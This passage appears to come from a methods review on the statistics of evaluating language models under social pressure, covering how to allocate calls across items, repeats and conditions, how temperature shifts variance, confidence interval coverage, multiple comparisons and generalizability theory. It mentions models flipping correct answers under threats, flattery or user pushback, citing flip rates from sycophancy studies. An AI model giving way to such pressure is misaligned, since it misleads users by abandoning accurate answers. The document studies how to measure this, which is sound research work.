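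Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On their programming problems, unlimited repeats would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by only 14% in the median case and 23% at most. But they were estimating each model's own score, so their data noise included all the variation in difficulty between problems, most of which cancels in a paired comparison. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers less random than the more usual 0.7 to 1. About 80% of their problems had the same pass or fail result on all five runs. Temperature also mattered in Wang's data. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

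A manipulation effect is a paired comparison, so Wang's results are the better guide. However, they come entirely from tests of correctness without social pressure, and Wang did not adjust for clusters. The range that Yang and colleagues found between easily checked facts and personal choices suggests that pressure may also affect items more unevenly than a change of model does. If a threat had no effect on half the items in a test and raised the error rate on the other half by 60 percentage points, τ would be 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

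### The variance of a main effect

The same reasoning extends to a grid with several factors. Suppose every item appears under the same *C* conditions with *R* repeats, and each factor is on in half of the conditions, with every setting of the other factors equally common in both halves. To estimate the effect of a threat on one item, the evaluator subtracts the item's error rate with the threat off from its error rate with the threat on. The variance builds up in four steps:

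1. Each half contains *CR*/2 calls, so the noise in its error rate has variance σ²/(*CR*/2) = 2σ²/(*CR*).
2. Subtracting one half from the other adds the two variances, which gives 4σ²/(*CR*).
3. The true effect differs between items with variance τ², so the estimated effect for a randomly chosen item has variance τ² + 4σ²/(*CR*).
4. Averaging over *N* independent items divides this by *N*.

variance of a main effect = (τ² + 4σ²/(*CR*)) / *N*

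An item's general difficulty does not appear in the formula because it is the same in both halves and cancels in the subtraction. The main effects of the other factors cancel in the same way. Raudenbush and Liu (2000) derived this formula in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* for experiments that compare two treatments at many clinics or schools. A site in those experiments corresponds to an item here, and a participant corresponds to a call.

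The variance of a main-effect estimate depends on the numbers of conditions and repeats only through their product, so 32 conditions run once are as good as 16 run twice, if both sets are balanced. More conditions give more information about interactions, while repeats measure σ² directly. But when a reduced set of conditions mixes a main effect with an interaction, any variation in that interaction from item to item adds to τ².

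For the grid of six pressures and 500 items, we use planning values of τ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.1. These assume a noisier test than the paired example, where σ² could be at most 0.065. With 64 conditions and 5 repeats, each item gets 320 calls and the standard error of a main effect is 0.91 points. Cutting this to 32 calls per item reduces the total from 160,000 calls to 16,000 but raises the standard error only to 1.02 points, because the other 90% of calls reduce only the σ² term, which is already small at 32 calls per item.

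Replacing *N* with *T*/(*CR*), where *T* is the total number of calls, shows how best to spread a fixed number of calls:

variance = (*CR*·τ² + 4σ²) / *T*

This grows with the number of calls per item. If only calls cost money, the evaluator should therefore use as many items as possible and call the model as few times as possible on each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic, with one response per prompt as the optimum. An effect measured within items needs at least two calls, one with the factor on and one with it off. With 16,000 calls and the same planning values, the options compare as follows:

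| Items | Calls per item | Standard error of a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 320 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 32 | 1.0 points |
| 1,600 | 10 | 0.7 points |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.5 points |

In the last row, different items would have to appear under different pairs of conditions to cover all six factors. The effects of the other factors would then not cancel within each item, so 0.5 is slightly optimistic.

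New items have an advantage only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the ones tested. If the claim is only about the 500 items, τ² drops out and the variance is 4σ²/*T*. The standard error is then 0.5 points for 16,000 calls, however the evaluator divides them between conditions and repeats. Adding items also stops helping once the benchmark is exhausted, and the error due to prompt wording remains, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

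### When each item has a price

Somebody has to write each item, check the right answer and find a wrong answer that is plausible enough to push. Let *c* be the cost of preparing an item, measured in calls, and let *m* = *CR* be the number of calls made on it. A budget *B* then pays for *N* = *B*/(*c* + *m*) items, and the variance becomes

(τ² + 4σ²/*m*)(*c* + *m*) / *B* = (*c*τ² + 4σ² + *m*τ² + 4σ²*c*/*m*) / *B*

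Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

*m*\* = 2σ√*c* / τ

With τ = 0.2, σ² = 0.1 and *c* = 10, the optimum is 10 calls per item. A budget equal to the price of 16,000 calls covers 800 items and gives a standard error of 1.0 points. Using 5 or 20 calls per item instead raises the standard error by only 6%. Using two calls per item, the best choice when items are free, would raise it by 34%.

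At the prices used earlier, a call with a short answer costs about 2 cents. If an item costs $5 to write and check, *c* is about 220 and the best number of calls per item is about 47. If the model reasons at length and each call costs 20 cents, *c* falls to about 25 and the best number of calls per item falls to 16. When calls are more expensive, it is therefore better to use more items with fewer calls on each, as long as the cost of writing an item stays the same.

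Raudenbush and Liu obtained the same square-root rule, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar one for a single model's score. On Zhou and colleagues' data, five runs per problem would be best if adding a problem used as much of the budget as about 88 runs. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate the variance components, for which two or three runs are enough.

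Using the rule requires estimates of τ² and σ², either from earlier tests or from a pilot. The evaluator can estimate σ² from the disagreement between repeats in the same cell. The observed variance of the item effects overestimates τ² because it includes noise, so the evaluator must subtract 4σ²/*m* from it. Wang tested the equivalent correction for differences between models on MATH500, with five answers per question. Without it, the estimate of data noise was off by about 70%, even after resampling to 2,000 questions. Adding questions did not reduce the error because every question contributed the same bias.

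The best design for estimating the average effect can be a poor one for detecting whether the effect varies. In one of Raudenbush and Liu's examples, 17 sites with 20 participants each gave an 81% chance of detecting the average effect but only a 34% chance of detecting that it differed between sites. An evaluator who wants to know which items are vulnerable therefore needs more calls per item than *m*\*. It may also help to give more repeats to the cells that are noisier in interim results.

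### Answer probabilities and temperature

Some interfaces show the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, the evaluator can read *p*ᵢ directly and σ² disappears. With 500 items, one call in each of two conditions and the same planning values, the standard error of the effect falls from 2.2 points to 0.9. This still measures the average error rate at the chosen temperature, provided the evaluator uses the probabilities for that temperature. Miller recommends this method wherever it is available. It does not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the final probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model happened to generate.

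Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick its most probable token every time, so repeated answers should agree. But Miller warns that this may only move the variance from within items to between them. Suppose that, across the items of a true-or-false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets items above one half right and items below it wrong. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature. The evaluator has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by adding repeats.

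Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, where the probabilities of a correct answer run evenly from 1/3 to 1, it raises the average from 67% to 75%. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, compared always choosing the most probable token with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 on four benchmarks. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with the most probable token and 29.0% with sampling. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, it scored 74.5% with the most probable token and 71.1% with sampling.

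Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how variance shifts with temperature. They asked a Qwen model to choose the better of two responses, using 48 wordings of the instructions and four repeats in each cell. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation between wordings rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The standard uncorrected estimate of the variation between wordings did not change, because the fall in variation between repeated calls offset the rise.

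Temperature zero can also distort a manipulation effect. Suppose a threat raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 40% on one two-option item and from 45% to 55% on another. At temperature zero, the first item shows no effect and the second changes from right to wrong, although the threat had three times as large an effect on the first. Temperature zero makes sense when the developer will deploy the model that way, but otherwise it measures something other than what the evaluator set out to measure.

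### How many items are enough

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how likely it is to detect an effect of a given size. This probability is the test's power. Miller gives the required number of items for comparing two models, and putting the variance of a main effect into that formula gives

*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (τ² + 4σ²/(*CR*)) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. With the usual planning values and 32 calls per item, detecting a main effect of 3 points takes about 460 items and 14,700 calls, so the design with 500 items and 16,000 calls is just large enough. With two calls per item, reaching the same power takes about 2,100 items but only 4,200 calls. An evaluator who tests all six pressures and divides the 5% significance level between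 them needs 54% more items with either number of calls per item.

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. To measure whether a threat works better alongside flattery, the evaluator divides each item's calls into four groups and takes the difference between two differences. Each group has *CR*/4 calls, so the noise variance is 4 × σ²/(*CR*/4) = 16σ²/(*CR*), four times that of a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) starts from this doubled standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the evaluator needs 16 times as much data, a factor of four for the noise and another four for the smaller effect. A test with 80% power for the main effect would have about 11% power for such an interaction.

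The factor of 16 does not hold exactly for a test with many calls per item, because adding items also averages out differences in the interaction between items. If τᵢₙₜ is the standard deviation of the interaction across items, the variance of the estimated interaction is (τᵢₙₜ² + 16σ²/(*CR*))/*N*. With 32 calls per item, detecting an interaction of 1.5 points takes about 1,700 items if the interaction is the same on every item, 3,100 if τᵢₙₜ is 0.2, and 7,300 if it is 0.4. These are roughly 4, 7 and 16 times the number needed to detect a main effect of 3 points. None of the sycophancy experiments discussed so far provides τᵢₙₜ for two user pressures, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from a pilot.

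These calculations apply to main effects, not to the separate effects that a regression estimates when its factors are coded 0 and 1. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* shows that in a three-factor trial, adding all the interactions makes the variance of each separate effect four times as large, because the estimate uses only a quarter of the data. In a grid of six pressures, each separate effect would use only 2 of the 64 conditions, making the noise variance 32 times as large. An evaluator who plans for main effects but reports separate effects could have far less power than expected.

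The smaller budget is still enough to detect large interactions. With 500 items, 32 calls per item and τᵢₙₜ = 0.2, a balanced design has 80% power to detect an interaction of 3.8 points, as long as the chosen conditions do not confound it with another effect. This design would easily detect the interactions of 12 and 14 points that came purely from converting log-odds into percentages.

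## Simulation tests of confidence intervals

A budget of 16,000 calls spread evenly over 64 conditions leaves 250 responses per condition. An evaluator who also wants separate results for five question types has only 50 responses for each combination of condition and type. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With only 50 responses, few of them wrong, the approximation can be poor.

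### How a simulation tests an interval

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Researchers cannot measure coverage in a real evaluation because they don't know the true rate. Statisticians therefore pick a true rate, generate many artificial datasets from it, calculate the interval for each one, and count how many intervals contain that rate.

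Arithmetic can sometimes show that an interval has poor coverage, without a simulation. If a model's true error rate is 2%, it has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of making no errors on 50 items. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 64%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran this kind of test on 80,000 simulated datasets. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on the spread of averages across many resamples of the observed results, also had poor coverage. The Wilson interval (1927) and a Bayesian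 interval whose prior treats every accuracy as equally likely both did well.

The test favoured the Bayesian interval because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval tended to be too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. But coverage can still be poor at particular accuracies even when the average over many accuracies is good.

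In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more extreme pass rates while developing evalstats, a software package that chooses an interval to suit the data. Seven of the 12 true pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The table shows average coverage by number of items and the lowest coverage in any setting, including settings with only 10 items.

| 95% interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Lowest |
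|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the standard interval: resampling 15 correct answers can only produce 15 correct answers. Arawjo advises against using it with fewer than 100 items. The same warning applies to resampling whole items, as Jo and Wilson do for perturbed versions of a question, when there are few items.

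### The Wilson interval in a small cell

The standard interval calculates its standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses when there are no errors. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* would lie within *z* standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. Solving that condition for *p* gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

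where *n* is the number of responses and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose a model gets 2 of 20 independent items wrong under a threat. The standard interval runs from −3.1% to 23.1%, and the Wilson interval from 2.8% to 30.1%. The Bayesian interval, which takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a Beta(3, 19) distribution, is almost the same at 3.0% to 30.4%.

The Wilson interval's coverage falls below 95% in some cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a low of 89%, with 11 responses and a true rate of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, almost always covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is somewhat wider.

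### Clustered and paired results

The Wilson formula assumes independent responses, so it does not apply directly to several responses from one item. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions by giving each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy. When data were scarce, even intervals based on the clustered standard error had too little coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

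Answers in the same cluster were strongly correlated, with a correlation above 0.59 in half of the simulated tests. That may be realistic for one item under many pressures, but the Bayesian model had the advantage of assuming the same distribution of correlations that generated the data. An evaluator with ten clusters should be suspicious of any interval that depends on estimating the correlation between answers.

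For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation between the two sets of answers. Arawjo found that an older and simpler method, the Bonett-Price interval, had better worst-case coverage, at 92% compared with 89% for the Bayesian model. It adds one imaginary item that got worse and one that got better, then applies the ordinary paired formula. If a threat makes the model fail on 4 of 20 items and improves none, the ordinary interval for the effect runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −2.3 to 38.6, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the threat has no effect. The more cautious method also detected fewer real differences in Arawjo's simulations, 20% compared with 24% for the Bayesian model.

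Reliable intervals are easier to get for main effects. Each item's effect is an average over many calls, so it can take many values between −1 and 1, and a few lucky answers matter less. For paired differences between continuous scores, Arawjo found that the ordinary *t* interval, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier, had 95% coverage on average with only 15 items, and 87% in the worst setting. An evaluator can therefore often trust the interval for a main effect from 50 items even when the interval for any single condition in the same grid is unreliable.

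None of these methods corrects for a grader that makes mistakes. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, an automated judge agreed well with humans (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.81), yet tests on its raw scores found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this by estimating the judge's bias from a random sample of human-labelled replies and subtracting it. With 1,000 judged replies, 50 human labels and a squared correlation of 0.4 between judge and humans, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 81 human labels alone.

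### Repeats that narrow the interval

Cheng and colleagues repeated a random 220 of 880 tasks from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and got confidence intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling with the same number of runs. The gain depends on how often the repeats agree with the first run. For the simpler of their two intervals, the margin is about ±1.0 percentage points if all 220 repeats agree and ±2.1 points if ten disagree, compared with about ±2.6 points for random sampling when half the runs succeed. The method worked well on LiveCodeBench because a median of 89% of tasks had the same result on all five runs. Without any repeats, the method's intervals were a median of 56% wider than those from random sampling.

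The intervals were also conservative, with coverage between 99.2% and 100% in the replays. They estimate the average over a fixed set of recorded runs, so they do not apply to new tasks. The method's advantage in interval width disappeared when a run could contain several attempts and the evaluator had to reserve calls for all of them. With up to two agent attempts per run, the method gave the narrower interval in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

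An evaluator could treat each cell of a perturbation grid as a task, run every cell once, and run a random quarter of the cells again. This would suit a model that nearly always gives the same answer when a cell is rerun. Estimating a main effect, such as that of a threat, would require separate 97.5% intervals for the halves of the grid with and without the threat, to keep 95% coverage for the difference between them.

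### No failures in 50 trials

Suppose a model makes no errors in 50 independent trials, and the evaluator fixed that number in advance. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

This is a one-sided 95% bound, so the result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is higher, at 7.1%, because it is set to have only a 2.5% chance of falling below the true rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of this problem.

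Testing for small failure rates takes far more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials without a failure. Kaur also finds that 520 prompts without a failure favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

The trials must be independent. Ten items with five repeats each are not 50 independent trials if the claim concerns new items. Some items might fail every time, and even if none of the ten fail, such items could still make up as much as 26% of the population.

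If all 64 conditions pass 50 independent trials each, the 5.8% upper bound on the failure rate applies even to the worst condition, without a correction for multiple comparisons. If that condition's true failure rate were 5.8% or higher, it would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. The bound is not valid for conditions selected because they had no failures in a grid where others did. If all 64 had a true failure rate of 5.8%, about three would show no failures by chance.

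### Comparing many conditions

The 64 conditions form 2,016 pairs. If no conditions differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 100 false discoveries. Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the previous adjusted value to match it.

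Chandrahas (2026) used this correction in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, to reanalyse the published MMLU scores of nine models. Although the test has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. All three would have been significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test without the correction. Pairing the models' answers by question would probably have made the comparison more sensitive, but Chandrahas had only their overall accuracies.

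The problem is clearer when failures are rare. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 under the plain version. The standard interval for the difference would just exclude zero, but the study's interval, built from two Wilson intervals, includes zero, running from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The p-value was 0.116 before correction for the other safety comparisons and 0.579 after.

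Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In a demonstration with a small model, Arawjo compared eight prompts, or 28 pairs, on samples of 20 items. In about 90% of samples, at least one corrected bootstrap interval failed to contain the true difference. This happened in only 0.6% of samples with corrected Bonett-Price intervals, but those intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 items, they ruled it out in 97%.

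Deciding on a short list of comparisons in advance keeps the intervals narrower. Correcting for six main effects raises the multiplier in a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.64. Correcting for all 2,016 pairs of conditions raises it to about 4.2, which makes the interval more than twice as wide as an uncorrected one.

### The worst of many conditions

An evaluator who reports the condition with the highest error rate is making many comparisons, even without a formal test. Suppose 16 conditions all have a true error rate of 20%, and each gets 50 independent responses. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overestimate as the standard error times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables. For 16 conditions, the expected maximum is 1.77, so the highest observed rate will average about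 30%. In 39% of such experiments, at least one condition's Wilson interval will lie entirely above 20%.

Using the same items in every condition reduces the bias, because an unusually hard set of items raises all the rates together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the conditions' errors, the expected maximum falls to about 27%.

*Shrinkage* pulls each observed rate towards the average. The amount depends on reliability, the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from true differences. If the 16 observed rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 8 points, their variance is 64 square points. Sampling noise accounts for 32 of these, so the reliability is 0.5, and an observed rate of 35% shrinks to 27.5%. Shrinkage takes no extra calls, but it assumes that the conditions resemble one another. If one combination of pressures is far worse than the rest, shrinkage will understate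 the danger that the evaluator was looking for.

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias directly, also without new calls. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of tasks, 268 out of 500 for SWE-bench Verified, and find the leader in each sample. The estimate is the leader's score in the sample minus its score on the full test, scaled down for the difference in size. When they chose a leader on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. The mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of tasks, so it gives weaker support for using the method on 50 tasks.

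Retesting the apparent worst condition on items not used in the first search avoids these assumptions. With 200 new items, the estimate has no selection bias, and its standard error at a 20% error rate is 2.8 points. The 200 calls are about 1% of the 16,000-call budget, but writing the items at $5 each would cost $1,000. Setting aside existing items avoids that cost but makes the first search less precise. Rerunning the original items requires no new or reserved items, but it removes only the bias from randomness in the model's answers and leaves the bias from the choice of items. Retesting only the apparent worst condition also cannot reveal a worse one that the first search missed.

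*Simultaneous intervals* are designed so that, 95% of the time, every condition's interval contains its true value. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of 16 intervals 99.7% coverage and raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.95. For a condition with 15 errors in 50 responses, the Wilson interval widens from 19–44% to 15–51%. Restoring the original width would take more than twice as many responses.

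An evaluator who only wants an upper limit on the worst condition's error rate can avoid that drawback. The highest of the conditions' ordinary one-sided 95% upper limits is valid for this purpose, because it is at least as high as the limit for the condition that is truly worst. If each condition has a sample size of 50 and the highest observed count is 15 errors, that limit is about 41%. This supports the claim that no tested condition has a true error rate above 41%, but not the claim that the condition with 15 errors is worse than the others.

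## Measured sources of variance in language model evaluations

The planning values used so far, τ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.1, were assumptions. Several recent studies have measured where the variance in real evaluations comes from, mostly for accuracy scores and for ratings that one model gives another. They found that the wording of the prompt and the model that grades the reply also add variance, which the formula for a main effect left out.

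### Generalizability theory

Many of these studies use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. It treats a score as the sum of contributions from several sources, such as the item, the wording and the grader, and their interactions. The evaluator first runs a small complete grid, called a G-study, to estimate a variance component for each source. In the D-study, which needs no new data, the evaluator divides each component by the number of levels that a proposed design would average over, then adds the results to predict that design's error variance.

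Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in which three models rate 120 written requests by learners of English. There are four wordings of the rating instructions and five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 ratings. Kishore generated the ratings artificially, so they illustrate the method rather than describe real models. The variance of the true differences between requests is 1.089. For a design with *W* wordings, *M* models and *R* runs, the error variance in ranking the requests is

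0.052/*W* + 0.154/*M* + 0.072/(*WM*) + 0.108/(*WMR*)

The variance component of 0.052 measures how much changing the wording reorders the requests, and the component of 0.154 measures how much changing the model does. Particular pairings of wording and model account for 0.072, and variation between runs accounts for 0.108. With one wording, one model and one run, the error variance is the sum of these four components, 0.386. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance due to true differences, is then 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74.

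| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per request | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.300 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.148 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.072 | 0.94 |

Running one configuration five times takes more inference than crossing two wordings with two models, and achieves much less. Yet the repeated runs agreed closely with one another (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an evaluator who checked only that agreement would have thought the ratings highly reliable.

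The evaluator also has to decide which sources count as error. If the same three models will always do the rating, their disagreement with other possible models doesn't matter, and the coefficient for four wordings, three models and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Estimates of variance components based on few levels are very imprecise. Kishore's estimate of the variance between the three models' average ratings is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings, which are easy to add.

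### Items and wordings on MMLU

Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applied the theory to real model answers. The MMLU grid had 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score. Questions that suited some models better than others added 10.5%, and overall differences between models added 6.7%. All terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across wordings.

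Messing then simulated evaluations at a range of budgets and compared three ways to allocate the calls. A standard plan asked each question once in a single wording, and a second plan asked it three times in the same wording. A guided plan used a 30-question pilot and a D-study to determine whether to add questions, wordings or repeats. It added questions first. After the remaining 170 questions ran out, the standard plan's error stopped falling, while the guided plan went on to add new wordings. At larger budgets, the guided plan's error was about half the standard plan's for the same number of calls. The plan with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the guided plan's error, depending on the budget. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets, compared with at least 97% for the guided plan.

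Once every question had been used, sampling more prompt wordings was therefore the only worthwhile use of the remaining budget, even though wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Evaluators with a fixed benchmark and a generous budget are often in this position. The gain assumes that the evaluator wants a result that holds across wordings, and it was probably small in absolute terms because accuracy varied little between wordings.

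The 2.7% wording share also depends on which wordings Messing included. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it ran past the length limit. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report results in *Brittlebench* that seem to contradict Messing's. They altered benchmark questions in ways that preserve the correct answer, such as typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases, and split the variance in correctness into differences between items and changes within the same item. Changes within items made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They made up over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of difficult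 science questions, but differences between items were larger on four other tests.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the alterations. Across six multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their within-item share of variance includes chance variation and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

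The percentages in the two studies are also shares of different totals, the variance of single answers in *Brittlebench* and the variance of an average in Messing. Suppose that differences between items and item-specific effects of wording contribute equally to the variance of single answers. Averaging over 200 items and 4 wordings divides the item variance by 200 and the variance from item-specific wording effects by 800, so the wording share falls from 50% to 20%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many items, wordings and repeats a published percentage is based on before using it in a design calculation.

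*Brittlebench* also tested pairs of alterations, using Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either alteration alone, and the effect depended on their order. These alterations changed the surface of the text and did not apply social pressure, but the results are a reason not to assume that effects are additive.

### Repeats and graders

Published estimates of the share of variance due to repeats range from under 1% to nearly half. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) puts it at 0.6% in a comparison of models and 1.2% in a comparison of reasoning strategies. But its repeat effect measures only differences between the scores of whole runs. If one item goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the run's score stays the same, and both changes fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

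*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined models as graders, with 50 trials per question and more than 10,000 judgments. Noise within a judge accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. It estimates that a single run of 100 pairwise comparisons contains about 14 wrong outcomes, and that a majority vote over 11 runs reduces this to about 5. This noise matters most for verdicts on single items, such as flips, and largely averages out over many items.

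Repeated calls can also fail to measure noise without anyone noticing. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated calls at first returned an identical stored reply because the service relaying them cached responses. The measured noise would have been zero, but identifiers attached to the responses revealed the problem.

The choice of grader often matters more than the noise in its ratings. Messing had three judge models rate 141 replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The main effect of wording was under 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats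 would require 120 times as many ratings as the one-judge, one-wording design and cut the error by only a further 5%.

Adding items does not correct for a bad choice of judge, and it can make the reported interval misleading. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. The interval shrank around the average for that judge and wording, which differed from the average over all the judges and wordings.

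Anand derived the limit for ranking systems. Let σₛ² be the variance of true differences between systems, and σₛⱼ² the variance due to judges favouring different systems. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

however many items the evaluator uses. From 350,000 judgments, Anand estimated this ceiling for questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, scored on a 0–5 scale. It was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current judges alone. Asking which of two replies was better raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller experiment. The same system, however, won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

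In a perturbation grid, subtracting the neutral condition's score from the pressured condition's score cancels a judge's general strictness, but not strictness that changes with the condition. For example, a judge may count polite, hedged replies as giving in, and flattery may produce more of them. By Anand's reasoning, adding judges reduces this error, but adding items does not. Using multiple-choice answers that a program can read avoids it.

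### The largest source changes with the task

*Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure the sources of variance in flips. It analysed 7,800 conversations in which a user repeatedly pushed back against a model's position. The shares of variance below come from its published variance components.

| Conversation | Flip rate | Model | Topic | Remainder |
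|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about an opinion | 34% | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Question with a false premise | 66% | 8% | 57% | 36% |
| Question based on a stereotype | 76% | 9% | 52% | 39% |

In debates, the model arguing mattered most, but this result is uncertain because another estimation method put the topic slightly ahead. On the other two tasks, the topic mattered far more than the model under every method Schessl tried. Grading was less reliable for false premises, where two judges agreed poorly on flips (a Cohen's kappa of 0.36), than for debates, where they agreed well (0.88).

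The debates used the same pushback on every topic, starting with "I disagree, can you reconsider?", while the conversations about false premises used pushback written for each topic. The 57% therefore combines differences between topics with differences between the pushback messages, and this design cannot separate them.

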